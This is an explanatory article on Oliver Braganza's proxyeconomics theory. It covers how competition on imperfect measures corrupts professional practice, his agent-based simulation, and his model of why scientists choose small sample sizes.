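# Oliver Braganza's proxyeconomics: how competition on proxy measures corrupts them

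## Who Oliver Braganza is and what problem he studies

Oliver Braganza is a neuroscientist at the University of Bonn who also studies what happens when people compete on a measure that only roughly captures the competition's goal. For example, a university that wants good research may hire based on publication counts, and a school system that wants children to learn may rank its schools by test scores. Braganza calls the subject proxyeconomics, and his standard example of the problem comes from colonial Hanoi.

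*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), an article Braganza co-wrote, retells a story from the work of the historian Michael Vann. In the spring of 1902, French officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, began paying rat catchers for every rat corpse they handed in. Over the next months the number of corpses shot up, but the rats underground seemed as numerous as before. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so officials switched to paying for tails and opened the scheme to everyone, at one cent a tail. Thousands of tails came in, but then rats without tails began to appear around the city, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed. Some residents began farming rats. When the city ended the programme, people released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

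Vann, in Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, describes the story as "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful". Nobody can say how exact it is. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* reports that 20,112 rats were killed on 21 June 1902, but warns that the records are incomplete and the details fuzzy, so the story is better taken as an illustration than as evidence.

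In Braganza's vocabulary, the goal is what a competitive system is meant to achieve, in this case a city with fewer rats. The proxy is the measure that decides who wins, here the number of tails. Corruption happens when people's practices drift towards the proxy and away from the goal, as when people in Hanoi went from killing rats to cutting off their tails and breeding them. The rat farmers surely knew what they were doing, but corruption in this sense doesn't require cheating. If a professor has built a career on many small, quick experiments, the professor's doctoral students learn to work the same way, and may think of it simply as how the field does things. Braganza told the University of Bonn's *Research Studying Research* (2024) that unreliable results could pile up in this way without researchers having bad intent or even knowing about it. He calls this process cultural evolution,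 in which newcomers copy the winners' practices and the losers' practices disappear.

Hanoi paid everyone the same one-cent reward, and residents who disliked the scheme could ignore it. Braganza, however, is mainly concerned with systems that rank people and drop those at the bottom, where people who ignore the measure can lose their careers.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The Hanoi pattern is best known as Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the underlying observation in 1975 about monetary policy, where banks and traders respond to a government's attempts to steer the economy by financial quantities. The wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article about the auditing of universities. Donald Campbell, a social scientist who studied high-stakes testing in schools, proposed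 his own law in 1979: the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it should monitor.

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law overlap but differ. Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law concerns only the measure and has no degrees, since the measure is good until it becomes a target. Campbell's law is a matter of degree and includes damage to the activity itself. For example, when test scores become a target, they stop showing who knows the subject, as Goodhart's law predicts, but Campbell's law adds that lessons get worse because teachers spend them drilling the sort of question that comes up in the test. The measure can also be ruined without this damage, as when a school secretly falsifies its results but teaches as before.

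Braganza treats the laws as names for a single phenomenon, which he usually calls Goodhart's law. But by corruption he means a change in how people work, which is closer to Campbell's law.

Versions of the idea are older than either name. In management research, Steven Kerr's 1975 paper *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* argued that people do what earns the reward, even when the organisation hoped for something else. Economists have since worked out that the worse a measure of performance is, the weaker the incentive an employer should attach to it, down to a flat wage if the measure is useless. Many also assume that the market limits such mistakes, because firms with bad pay schemes lose out to firms with better ones.

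In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022), Braganza builds on this literature but doubts that the assumption applies to whole social systems. A firm that rewards the wrong thing can go bankrupt, but it is much less clear what comparable check exists on a country's universities or a whole market economy, so he expects the problem to be more serious there than inside companies.

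### The claim and its premises

Braganza's central claim is that any competition society runs for the sake of a goal is open to Goodhart's law. He assumes that people design competitive systems to serve an abstract purpose, or at least justify them by one. He also assumes that the practical mechanisms that decide the competition capture this purpose only approximately, and that their combined effect amounts to a score on a single scale. Competitors need to win, so they will aim at the score. Since the score and the purpose differ, some of what they do to raise the score will do nothing for the purpose, or will harm it.

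The premise about purpose is the easier one to attack. Nobody has written down what science or the market is for, and a cynic could say that the official purpose is only a public excuse. Braganza concedes that such goals are often extremely hard to define, but he assumes they exist because society would hardly maintain an artificial competition without one. He adds that anyone who refuses to name a goal cannot state Goodhart's law or notice when it applies. In practice, he suggests, one can often define a goal by identifying what fails to serve it. Findings that nobody can replicate, for example, do not serve the purpose of science, whatever that purpose is. He also points to scientists and bankers who report that competition keeps them from doing their jobs as they think they should, which suggests that they have some goal in mind. This is a reasonable working method, but if the goal stays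 vague, almost any practice that someone dislikes can be called corruption, and the theory is only as testable as the particular failure that a researcher can identify.

Braganza uses "proxy" to mean the summary of everything that counts towards winning a competition. This is broader than the everyday sense of a familiar number, such as quarterly profit or the journal impact factor, which reflects how often other researchers cite a journal's articles. A hiring committee that reads the candidates' papers, listens to their talks and debates their merits still ends with a ranking, and whatever produced that ranking is the proxy. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) explicitly includes expert judgement. It compares the proxy to the objective function in machine learning, the quantity that a program is trained to maximise or minimise.

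The proxy is by definition whatever makes people win, so replacing a crude number with a panel of experts, or with five numbers, may give a better proxy but will not get rid of proxies. This definition also makes it trivially true that winners score well on the proxy. To learn more than that, we have to know what a given proxy leaves out, and Braganza looks for that in how people construct it.

Proxy measures always leave something out, partly because some information comes too late. Journal editors would like to know whether other laboratories can replicate a study before accepting it, but that information doesn't exist yet, so it can't influence who gets hired on the strength of the publication. A company's quarterly report covers only that quarter, not the consequences ten years later. Money also limits what can be measured. A test can include only so many questions, and editors can ask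 only so many reviewers to read a manuscript.

Some aspects of the goal are hard to measure. Braganza argues that whatever is easiest to count is most likely to end up in the proxy, so corruption damages the aspects that are hard to count. This also makes corruption difficult to prove. He notes that much of the evidence for it consists of interviews, editorials and surveys, because the damage occurs in aspects nobody has measured. Some neglected aspects are eventually measured, such as whether a finding replicates. Because replication plays little part in competition, Braganza thinks it can serve as a fairly clean measure of how far practices have drifted.

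He illustrates the theory with five fields.

| Field | Goal | Proxy | Alleged corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | True and relevant research | Publication count, impact factor | Findings that do not replicate |
| Medicine | Patients' health | Patient numbers, profit | Poor care, overtreatment |
| Education | Knowledge and skills | Standardised test scores | Teaching to the test |
| Politics | Representation of voters | Publicity, votes | Populism, rule by lobbies |
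| Markets | Well-being | Income, profit, GDP | Financial crises, global warming |

Braganza labels the entries in the last column "corruption claims", and they differ a good deal in strength. Teaching to the test is close to a direct observation of people chasing a proxy. Global warming has many causes, and attributing it to competition for profit takes a much longer argument. Braganza offers part of that argument in the 2019 preprint, where he writes that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, whereas the material footprint of growth, including carbon dioxide, rises in proportion to income. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount of well-being but doubles the footprint. If that is right, GDP becomes a worse guide to welfare as a country gets richer. This doesn't show that competition caused the gap between GDP and welfare, and Braganza grants that any single study in these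 areas is hard to interpret by itself.

Proxy measures in these fields also stay in use despite criticism, such as teachers' complaints about standardised tests and scientists' complaints about the impact factor. Braganza calls this "lock-in", meaning that people know and value the goal, but competition keeps them from serving it well.

Braganza writes that he does not argue that anyone should, or can, avoid proxies, and that they deserve study precisely because there is often no alternative. We cannot look into students' heads, he said in an interview with the University of Bonn, *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). He said there that combining several measures almost always helps, particularly when they pick up different aspects of the goal. But measuring also takes resources. His father worked in a hospital for many years and was dismayed to see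 the balance of staff shift from medicine towards administration. Braganza cites the historian Jerry Muller, who argues that at some point one has to resist the urge to measure and control, which in practice means less competition, fewer proxies and more reliance on people's own wish to do their job well. Braganza does not say in the interview where that point lies.

### Career and main papers

Oliver Braganza was born in Fulda in 1984 and studied human biology and molecular biomedicine in Marburg and Bonn. He took his doctorate at Bonn's Institute for Experimental Epileptology and Cognition Research and stayed on to work on neural circuits. He began studying proxies because of his own profession, where many researchers worry that extreme competition is bad for the quality of science. He told the University of Bonn that he first took up the problem as part of metascience, the study of the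 academic system.

A small grant from the Volkswagen Foundation helped start the work. The foundation's project database lists 73,500 euros for *Proxy Economics* in 2018, from a programme for new ideas in the humanities and cultural studies. Braganza later added an affiliation with the Institute for Socioeconomics at the University of Duisburg-Essen. The university published a working paper in which he argues that unregulated markets nudge people's behaviour, and even their values, towards consuming more.

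In March 2024 the foundation awarded a much larger grant, about 1.8 million euros over four years, to a project with Braganza as lead applicant and partners in Bonn, Utrecht and Duisburg-Essen. The project aims to test predictions from simulations in laboratory experiments with human subjects. When the University of Bonn announced the project, it acknowledged that experiments had not yet corroborated such simulations. The university's undated profile page, *Dr. Oliver Braganza*, lists the epileptology institute as his work address. He is not an AI researcher, and little of his work discusses AI.

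Braganza's main papers on proxyeconomics began with a preprint on Campbell's law, posted in March 2018. By October 2019 he had changed its title to include the phrase "the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition". *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility*, which appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in final form in 2020, treats scientists' choice of small samples as an instance of proxyeconomics. The fullest statement of the theory appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* in February 2022, with a simulation of professionals who compete on a proxy and a title that no longer included the word "inevitable". Braganza's joint article with John, Caldwell and the biologist Dakota McCoy extends the idea to brains, animals and machines under the name proxy failure. It appeared online in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in June 2023 and is part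 of the journal's 2024 volume. Braganza has since returned to markets with *Nudging society to consume* (2025), in the *Review of Evolutionary Political Economy*.

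## A simulation of professionals competing on a proxy

Braganza built an agent-based computer model to work out how far competition pulls people towards a proxy when they also care about the goal. In such a model, many simulated individuals, or agents, each follow simple rules while the researcher observes what happens to the group. Here the agents are professionals trying to stay in their profession. The model combines earlier work in economics, which modelled people choosing how hard to work, with research on cultural evolution, which modelled practices that spread whether or not anyone chooses them.

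### The two traditions behind the model

Economists' "multitasking" models describe an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks draws time away from the others, as in teaching to the test. George Baker's 2002 version uses an angle to represent how far the measured performance differs from what the employer wants. If both are on the same scale and the employee doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for a perfect measure, about 0.7 at 45° and zero at 90°. Some multitasking models also give the employee a moral reason to do the unmeasured work.

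In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) left such decisions out of their simulation of 100 laboratories, which competed on publications but never cheated or changed their methods on purpose. Each lab had an effort level e, from 1 to 100, for how carefully it avoided false positives (results that seem to confirm a false hypothesis). Careful work is slow, so at each step a lab started a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). In the runs where effort could change, a lab recognised a true hypothesis with probability 0.8 and mistook a false one for true with probability 0.8/(1 + 0.2e). One new hypothesis in ten was true, and journals published new findings only if they were positive.

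Under these formulas, labs that put in less effort publish more papers, and a larger share of those papers are false. A lab with effort 75 has a false positive rate of 5% and publishes about 0.08 papers per step, 36% of them false. Lowering effort to 15 raises the false positive rate to 20%, output to about 0.20 papers per step, and the share of false papers to 69%. At the end of each step, one of the older labs closes, and a new lab copies the methods of a successful one with occasional small changes. Over a million steps, effort fell to the bottom of its range. Smaldino and McElreath then made up to half of all studies replications of earlier work, and penalized the original lab 100 times the value of a paper for each failed replication. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

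Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* that Kohrt independently reprogrammed the model and found a coding error. Labs in the original program did not use the replication rates they inherited. Effort still collapsed with the error fixed, but labs went through a phase of doing almost nothing but low-effort replications before returning to new findings.

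Smaldino and McElreath called their own picture "somewhat pessimistic" because they believe most scientists want to discover the truth. Their model doesn't include that motive, and Braganza set out to add it.

### How the simulation works

Each of Braganza's agents has a practice angle θ, the direction in which the agent's way of working points, and an effort e, the amount of work the agent does. At θ = 0° the work serves the proxy alone. The goal angle γ between the proxy and the goal is the same for everyone. Three formulas then give what an agent achieves and what it costs:

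- proxy value = e · cos(θ)
- goal value = e · cos(γ − θ)
- effort cost = e² / talent

The fidelity of the proxy is cos(γ), the amount that one unit of effort aimed purely at the proxy contributes to the goal. Cost grows with the square of effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost.

Suppose an agent with a talent of 10, the average in the simulation, needs a proxy value of 9 to survive. The formulas then give the results below.

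| Practice angle θ | Effort needed | Cost | Goal value if γ = 45° | Goal value if γ = 120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9.0 | 8.1 | 6.4 | −4.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.7 | 9.5 | 9.0 | −1.3 |
| 45° | 12.7 | 16.2 | 12.7 | 3.3 |

With a goal angle of 45°, the cost of surviving is 16.2 for an agent who works purely for the goal, twice that for one who works purely for the proxy. Compromising at 22.5° adds only 1.4 to the cost of pure proxy work.

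At 120°, an agent who serves only the proxy harms the goal, and working harder increases the harm. Rat farming in Hanoi had this effect because it produced more rats along with more tails. An agent who served only the goal at this angle could never survive, because all their work would lower their score.

The level of competition, c, is the share of agents who count as losers at any moment. At c = 0.9, an agent has to be in the top tenth by proxy value to count as a winner. The survival threshold is the proxy value that separates winners from losers, and it moves as agents change their effort.

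The simulation models how agents feel about the threshold using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. An agent x points above the threshold gains x^0.88 in satisfaction, and an agent x points below it loses 2.25 times as much. At two points, the gain is 1.8 and the loss is 4.1. The curve flattens with distance from the threshold. One more point is worth 2.25 to an agent one point short, but only about 1.5 to an agent ten points short, so agents far behind may decide that trying harder isn't worth it.

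An agent's total satisfaction is this gain or loss, plus the goal value multiplied by the intrinsic incentive g, minus the effort cost. When g is 0, agents don't care about the goal, and when g is 1, each unit of goal value adds one unit of satisfaction.

In each time step, the agents, in random order, look at everyone's current scores, consider a few possible changes in effort and pick the one that would leave them most satisfied. Then each loser has a chance, 10% in the main runs, of being permanently removed from the profession. About 1% of agents are removed per step at c = 0.1 and about 9% at c = 0.9. Each replacement inherits a practice angle from a randomly chosen winner, with a random error of about 2°.

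In the main version, agents decide only how hard to work and keep the practice angle they started with. The program gives each newcomer a random talent, so talent can't build up over the generations, although practices can drift.

### Results after 100 steps

Braganza ran ten simulations of 100 agents for each level of competition. He spread the starting practice angles evenly between the proxy and the goal. In the first set of runs, the goal angle was 45° and the agents had no intrinsic incentive.

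Competition made talented agents more likely to survive, but it also favored agents who aimed at the proxy, and nobody could tell the two apart from their scores. Some talented losers contributed more to the goal than many winners. Braganza infers that people who call such systems meritocracies and people who call them rigged are probably both partly right.

Goal-oriented agents reacted most strongly to the level of competition. When competition was mild, they worked harder than the others because they needed more effort to reach the same score, and they contributed a great deal to the goal. When it was intense, they gave up first, even if they were talented.

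Both the proxy value and the goal value were highest at a competition level of about 0.6. This peak comes mainly from discouraged agents who stop trying, rather than from corruption. The best level was also about 0.6 with a perfect proxy, and about 0.7 when Braganza switched off the removal of losers. The peak disappeared when he both replaced the prospect-theory curve with a straight line and changed the selection rule. The advice to keep competition moderate therefore depends heavily on how people react to falling behind.

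Corruption mattered more when the proxy was worse. At a goal angle of 90°, the proxy value still peaked at around c = 0.6, but the goal did best under much milder competition, so anyone who watched only the proxy would have recommended far too much competition. Agents were also less satisfied the harder they had to compete, and at c = 0.9 their average satisfaction was below zero.

Adding an intrinsic incentive of g = 1 usually helped agents achieve the goal. But with proxies beyond 90°, it could lower their proxy scores, so a manager who trusted those scores would have concluded that the intrinsic incentive hurt performance.

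### The long run and lock-in

Braganza then ran the simulation for 10,000 steps with a goal angle of 45° and an intrinsic incentive of 1. As in Smaldino and McElreath's model, practices drifted towards the proxy, but here the drift stopped before practices served only the proxy.

The worked example helps to explain why. With g = 1, subtracting each agent's goal value from its cost of surviving leaves a net cost of 1.7 for the agent at 0°, 3.5 for the one at 45°, and only 0.5 for the one at 22.5°. Reaching the threshold takes the least effort through pure proxy work, but this work gives so little satisfaction that agents who drift too close to the proxy are, on average, not motivated enough to keep up.

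Braganza equates this resting point with lock-in, because the group stays there even though every agent can see how little their own work contributes to the goal. He thinks this could explain the complaints about competition he cites from real professions.

More competition made practices drift faster but hardly changed where they ended up in the long run. That depended mainly on the goal angle and the strength of the intrinsic incentive. On this model, a profession that halved its competitive pressure and changed nothing else would reach roughly the same practices, but later.

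Less competition still had other benefits in the long run. The goal value was highest at a competition level of about 0.2, because agents put in less effort overall when competition was stronger. They were also unhappier under stronger competition.

Braganza changed the intrinsic incentive from 0 to 1 between the two sets of runs, so the fall in the best level from 0.6 to 0.2 may not be due to time alone. In Braganza's 2019 preprint, which used an incentive of 1 in the short run, the goal value stopped improving at a competition level of about 0.4. Much of the fall therefore seems to come from the agents' motivation, presumably because people who care about their work need less competitive pressure.

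In another version, agents could adjust their practice angle as well as their effort. The equilibrium practice angle roughly doubled, so practices ended up much closer to the goal. Agents reached this equilibrium almost at once, and the level of competition no longer had much effect on how fast they did. Braganza expects real professions to lie between the two versions, since people learn some practices from their mentors and choose others themselves.

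The equilibrium itself persisted in every check he made. He varied the parameters one at a time and repeated this from different starting values. He also tried a simple reward for winning and penalty for losing, and a rule under which the highest scorers had the most successors. In the preprint he let agents see only 9 or 22 neighbours instead of the whole group, which made the results more variable but did not otherwise change them.

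The preprint reports the same equilibrium, yet its title calls corruption "inevitable". Some drift will occur whenever the proxy is imperfect, so the word is fair in that sense, but it would be misleading if it suggested that practices must end up serving the proxy alone. In the model, that happens only when people have little or no wish to serve the goal.

### A rival explanation without intrinsic motivation

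It may be possible to stop the slide even if no one wishes to serve the goal. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, extended Smaldino and McElreath's model by letting labs put effort into theory, which helps them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. The labs still cared only about publishing positive results. With minimum effort, 1% of a lab's hypotheses were true, and with very high effort this approached 25%.

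This created two stable outcomes. In the bad one, labs made as little effort as possible and labelled everything true. In the good one, they worked carefully and produced few false positives, because a lab that cut its effort would pick worse hypotheses, find fewer positive results and publish less. A field's starting point determined which outcome it reached. Surprisingly, when every lab had hypotheses with a 25% chance of being true regardless of effort, the bad outcome prevailed again, because labs no longer had to work for better hypotheses.

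Stewart and Plotkin were responding to Smaldino and McElreath, not Braganza, but their result matters for his theory. In Braganza's main example, fully serving the goal always makes survival harder. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, careful work can raise the score, so researchers can stay honest even if none of them has any ideals. When hypotheses had at most a 25% chance of being true and there was no replication, this outcome was stable only if careful methods could reduce the false positive rate to 8% or less.

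The two models also lead to different advice. Braganza's implies that a field with declining standards should protect its members' motivation, while Stewart and Plotkin's implies that it should look for ways to make good theory lead to more publications. A field could do both, and finding out which matters more would take data on real laboratories.

### Three remedies

Braganza draws three remedies from his model: better proxies, less competition and stronger intrinsic motivation.

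Better proxies are the most reliable of the three. Institutions can find and fix a measure's weak spots, for example by improving peer review, or they can penalise particular corrupt practices. No repair will make a proxy perfect, though. Braganza suspects that complex systems offer more ways to game a measure, and that the goal angle in real societies is therefore often closer to 90° than to 0°.

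Less competition slows corruption, which gives institutions more time to repair the proxy. If nobody uses that time, the model suggests that practices will decline anyway. When a proxy can't be improved, very mild competition may be best. Where better measures and regulation would both cost too much, Braganza mentions partial lotteries, which leave some of the outcome to chance.

Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, simulated a version of this idea. Funders drew lots among proposals that passed a threshold for rigorous methods, and this reduced false discoveries. It worked especially well when journals also published more negative results and reviewed papers better. Because the threshold improves the proxy as well as the lottery weakening competition, the result is only weak evidence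 about lotteries alone.

The third remedy is to strengthen people's wish to serve the goal. Braganza treats the intrinsic incentive as the product of how much people value the goal and how well they know the effects of their own work on it. A doctor who cares a lot but never learns what happened to former patients therefore has a weak intrinsic incentive. He suggests education, awareness campaigns and more teaching of the humanities, but he doesn't use the model to test whether these would work. The version of the model in which agents chose their own practices suggests that professional autonomy could also help if people care enough about the goal.

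### How much depends on the assumptions

The proxy in the simulation never changes, whereas real institutions revise their measures. Braganza concedes that if they regularly find and remove corrupt practices, the short-run results may be a better guide than the equilibrium. He also suggests that these corrections may be slow, because the winners of a competition usually have the most say in its rules, as when successful scientists decide what counts as good science, and they have little reason to question the measure that made them successful.

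All the agents share one goal, care about it equally and know exactly how much they contribute to it. People in a real profession disagree about its purpose and often can't tell whether their work has helped. They also differ in how much they care, and Braganza says this variation would be easy to add to the model.

A more serious limitation is that competition in the model can't change anyone's motivation. Newcomers inherit practices from winners, but the intrinsic incentive stays fixed. If young professionals also picked up their mentors' attitudes, competition might gradually weaken the motivation that stops corruption from growing, or it might strengthen it. In the preprint, Braganza suggests letting how much people value the goal depend on those around them, but the simulation doesn't include this.

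Braganza did not fit the model to data from any real institution, but he points out that it reproduces several findings from experiments on contests, although he didn't design it to. People in these experiments often try hardest when competition is moderate, give up when they are far behind, and split into high-effort and low-effort groups. This is good evidence for the part of the model about effort, but much weaker evidence for the part about corruption, because most such experiments give people only one thing to work on. The closest comparison Braganza found was with contests in which players could sabotage one another, where stronger competition led to more sabotage.

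Braganza writes that the relative strength of moral and competitive motives is unknown, particularly for real professionals, whose careers and patients may matter to them far more than anything in a laboratory game. His value of 1 for the intrinsic incentive is an illustration, so the simulation can't be used to predict how corrupt any actual profession is.

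## Predictions about real institutions: sample sizes in science and selling in markets

Braganza applies his theory to real institutions without first measuring anyone's motives. He looks at how an institution produces its proxy, identifies the information lost in the process, and predicts which distortion will follow. For example, if a company is judged by its quarterly reports, he expects its managers to neglect investments that pay off later.

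His most detailed example is the sample size of scientific studies. Here the flaw in the proxy is positive publication bias, journals' tendency to publish studies that find an effect and reject those that don't. Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical researchers’ perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, cite a project that repeated 100 studies from top psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. If journals published everything, a figure of 97% would mean that psychologists almost never test a false hypothesis or miss a true one.

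Journals do have a legitimate reason for this bias. A study that finds nothing may simply have been too small to detect the effect.

### Power and false positives

Suppose a laboratory gives a drug to one group of people and not to another, and compares their average memory scores. The averages will differ a little by luck even if the drug is useless. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. This 5% is the false positive rate, α.

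Statistical power is the probability that the study gets a significant result if the drug works. It depends on the number of people and on the effect size, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Psychologists often call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For a medium effect, 64 people per group give a power of 0.8, the level researchers usually aim for, while four per group give about 0.09.

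Low power also makes positive findings less trustworthy. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. With a power of 0.8, it will find 16 of the true ones, and 4 of the 80 false ones (5%) will also test positive. So 80% of its positive findings are true, a share statisticians call the positive predictive value. With a power of 0.09, the laboratory finds fewer than two of the true hypotheses but still gets four false positives.

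Methodologists have complained about small samples since at least 1962, but a review of neuroscience still found average statistical power between 8% and 31% in various subfields. *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility* suggests that the complaints have had so little effect because small samples are economically rational for researchers.

### The profit from a study

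In the model, a scientist earns money only by publishing, and journals accept only positive findings. The profit from one study is

profit = IF × [α(1 − b) + power × b] − s

Here b is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and s is the number of subjects in each of two equal groups. IF, the "income factor", is the number of subject pairs that the income from one publication pays for. The term in square brackets is the probability of a positive finding, whether true or false. Each pair of subjects costs one unit, and every study must have at least four pairs.

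For an effect size of 0.5 and an IF of 200, the table compares the smallest possible study with one of 45 subjects per group.

| Share of hypotheses true (b) | Subjects per group | Power | Income | Profit | Positive findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.09 | 14 | 10 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 0.65 | 70 | 25 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.09 | 12 | 8 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 45 | 0.65 | 34 | −11 | 76% |

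When half of the hypotheses are true (b = 0.5), profit peaks at about 45 subjects per group. When only a fifth are true (b = 0.2), it peaks at the minimum of 4. An additional pair of subjects never raises power by much more than 1.5 percentage points. That increase brings in up to about 1.5 units of income at b = 0.5, which is more than the pair costs, but only about 0.6 at b = 0.2, which is less. False positives carry no extra cost, so a scientist who tested only false hypotheses, with four subjects per group, would still make an average profit of 6 per study.

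In this example, the best sample size stays at the minimum until b reaches 0.3 or 0.4, then rises steeply before levelling off. Most values of b therefore lead to either very low or fairly high power. When each publication brings in more income, the rise happens at lower values of b, so even scientists with hypotheses that are unlikely to be true find larger studies worthwhile.

The model has no equivalent of the intrinsic incentive in Braganza's simulation, so these scientists don't care whether their findings are true. Braganza notes that the same sample sizes could emerge without deliberate calculation if scientists who happened to use profitable ones survived and passed on their habits, as in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

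The formula maximises profit per study, which is questionable because a laboratory with a fixed supply of subjects might care more about profit per subject. At b = 0.5, eleven studies with four pairs each would cost slightly less than one study with 45 pairs and would bring in a total profit of about 112 instead of 25. The incentive to run small studies may therefore be stronger than in the model, unless each study also takes a lot of work to prepare and write up.

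### How the predictions fared

Braganza contrasts his predictions with what one might expect if scientists chose sample sizes purely for the good of science.

| | Samples chosen for profit | Samples chosen for science |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely hypotheses | Smaller samples | Larger samples |
| Larger effects | Larger samples | Smaller samples |
| More income per publication | Larger samples | No difference |
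| Statistical power | Clusters at very low and very high values | One cluster around 80% |
| Replication rate | Below 50% | Above 50% |

The prediction about power has the best support. Several reviews of neuroscience and biomedical research found the two clusters, and none found a cluster around 80%. But other causes could produce the same pattern. If every laboratory used 20 subjects per group out of habit, power would be about 9% for an effect size of 0.2 and 96% for an effect size of 1.2. A field that studied many small and many large effects would then show both clusters, even if nobody's income depended on publishing.

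To predict replication rates, Braganza drew 1,000 random combinations of effect size, income and b, and calculated the most profitable sample size for each. He matched the effect sizes to published ones but had to guess the distributions of income and b. In the scenarios he considers more realistic, where most hypotheses are false, the average positive predictive value was between 0.26 and 0.40. This is roughly the highest replication rate one could expect, since false findings replicate only by luck.

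Two reports from the pharmaceutical industry gave replication rates of 11% and 22%, and three academic projects in psychology, economics and the social sciences gave 36%, 61% and 62%. These rates are low, but the highest two are well above what the realistic scenarios allow. Braganza suggests that the fields may differ in how many of their hypotheses are true. That could be right, but nobody knows b for any of these fields. The model can match almost any replication rate by adjusting b, so matching the observed rates gives it little support.

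On unlikely hypotheses, Braganza points out that prestigious journals seem to publish studies with particularly small samples. This fits the model if these journals prefer surprising claims, although one might expect the most closely reviewed papers to have the best methods. The evidence is indirect because he uses a journal's prestige to stand in for how unlikely its hypotheses were.

The raw data on effect sizes contradict the prediction, because studies with larger samples tend to report smaller effects. Braganza replies that publication bias would produce this pattern even if the prediction were correct. In a small study, only an exaggerated effect reaches significance, so the small studies that get published report effects that are too large, which statisticians call the winner's curse. To avoid this bias, he suggests comparing the sample sizes of the original studies in each subfield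 with effect sizes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies.

The prediction is also shaky because the best sample size first rises and then falls as the effect size grows. With b = 0.5 and an IF of 200, the formula gives a best sample of 4 per group for an effect size of 0.2, about 45 for 0.5, and about 24 for 1.0. Small effects are too expensive to pursue, and very large ones are so easy to detect that more subjects add little. A negative correlation between sample size and effect size among medium and large effects would therefore fit the model even without the winner's curse.

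Braganza knew of no direct test of whether scientists use larger samples when a publication earns them more. The closest evidence he found comes from social psychology, where studies with larger samples had lower costs per subject. In the model, cheaper subjects have the same effect as more income per publication. But scientists who cared only about the truth would also recruit more subjects when subjects were cheaper, so this finding doesn't favor the model over that explanation.

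Cobey and colleagues surveyed 1,630 biomedical researchers, of whom 72% agreed that their field had a reproducibility crisis. Asked what causes irreproducible results, 62% said that pressure to publish contributes always or very often, and 56% said the same of low statistical power. Only 20% said it of fraud, which fits Braganza's view that corruption doesn't require cheating. However, only 7% of the researchers who received the survey answered it, and they may have been unusually worried about the problem. Their answers also can't establish whether publication pressure keeps samples small.

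Small samples have other plausible causes, including a shortage of patients with a rare disease, limits on the use of animals, and poor intuitions about statistics. Flexible data analysis can also produce false findings at any sample size. Braganza acknowledges that scientific considerations must play some part in sample sizes. He proposes fitting his model and its rivals to the same data on power, then checking whether the values of b, effect size and income that his model requires match the real ones. An even more informative test would be to see how sample sizes change when a funder changes how much a publication is worth in some fields but not in others.

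### Paying for null results

If publication bias gives an advantage to scientists who use small samples, one remedy is to let scientists publish well-supported null results. Harlan Campbell and Paul Gustafson proposed a procedure for this called conditional equivalence testing, and Braganza added it to his model.

Before the study, the scientist sets a bound, ideally the smallest effect that would be of interest. If the ordinary test finds no significant effect, a second test checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than the bound, in either direction. If so, the scientist can publish the result as a well-supported null. Otherwise, the study is inconclusive and stays unpublished. Small studies rarely pass the second test, which gives scientists a reason to run larger ones.

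How well this works in the model depends on the bound. If the bound equals the expected effect of 0.5, with b = 0.2 and an IF of 200 as before, the most profitable sample rises from 4 to nearly 80 per group. The share of positive findings that are true rises from 32% to about 80%. Most of the income now comes from null results, because most of the hypotheses are false. Fields with many false hypotheses end up with slightly larger samples than other fields, the reverse of the original prediction.

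Setting the bound at half the expected effect changes nothing in this example. Ruling out an effect half as large takes about four times as many subjects, and a study with about 300 pairs would cost more than the 200 that a publication earns. But across Braganza's wider range of scenarios, the stricter bound improved power in most cases. With the looser bound, at least 90% of positive findings were true in every scenario except those with low income per publication.

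These results assume that a null result earns as much as a positive one. This is optimistic, and Braganza warns elsewhere in the paper that negative results may not lead to funding even when journals publish them. He thinks partial adoption would still help, and that funders could make up some of the difference. The bound could also become a target itself. A scientist who sets it very wide can "support" a null result by ruling out only effects that nobody expected, so reviewers would have to approve the bound before seeing the data.

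The model also supports more funding per publication and more confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses that already have good evidence. Braganza is less keen on a well-known proposal to lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. In his model, this turns many kinds of research into a net loss, especially research on unlikely hypotheses.

### Firms, markets and whole societies

Bankruptcy eliminates firms with bad internal measures, but Braganza argues that nothing similar selects among whole societal systems, such as academia or the market itself. Competition between firms rewards profit, so it should make firms good at earning it. Whether it also makes people better off depends on how closely profit tracks welfare, and competition between firms does not correct that relationship. On this view, a market made up entirely of efficient firms could still serve its purpose badly.

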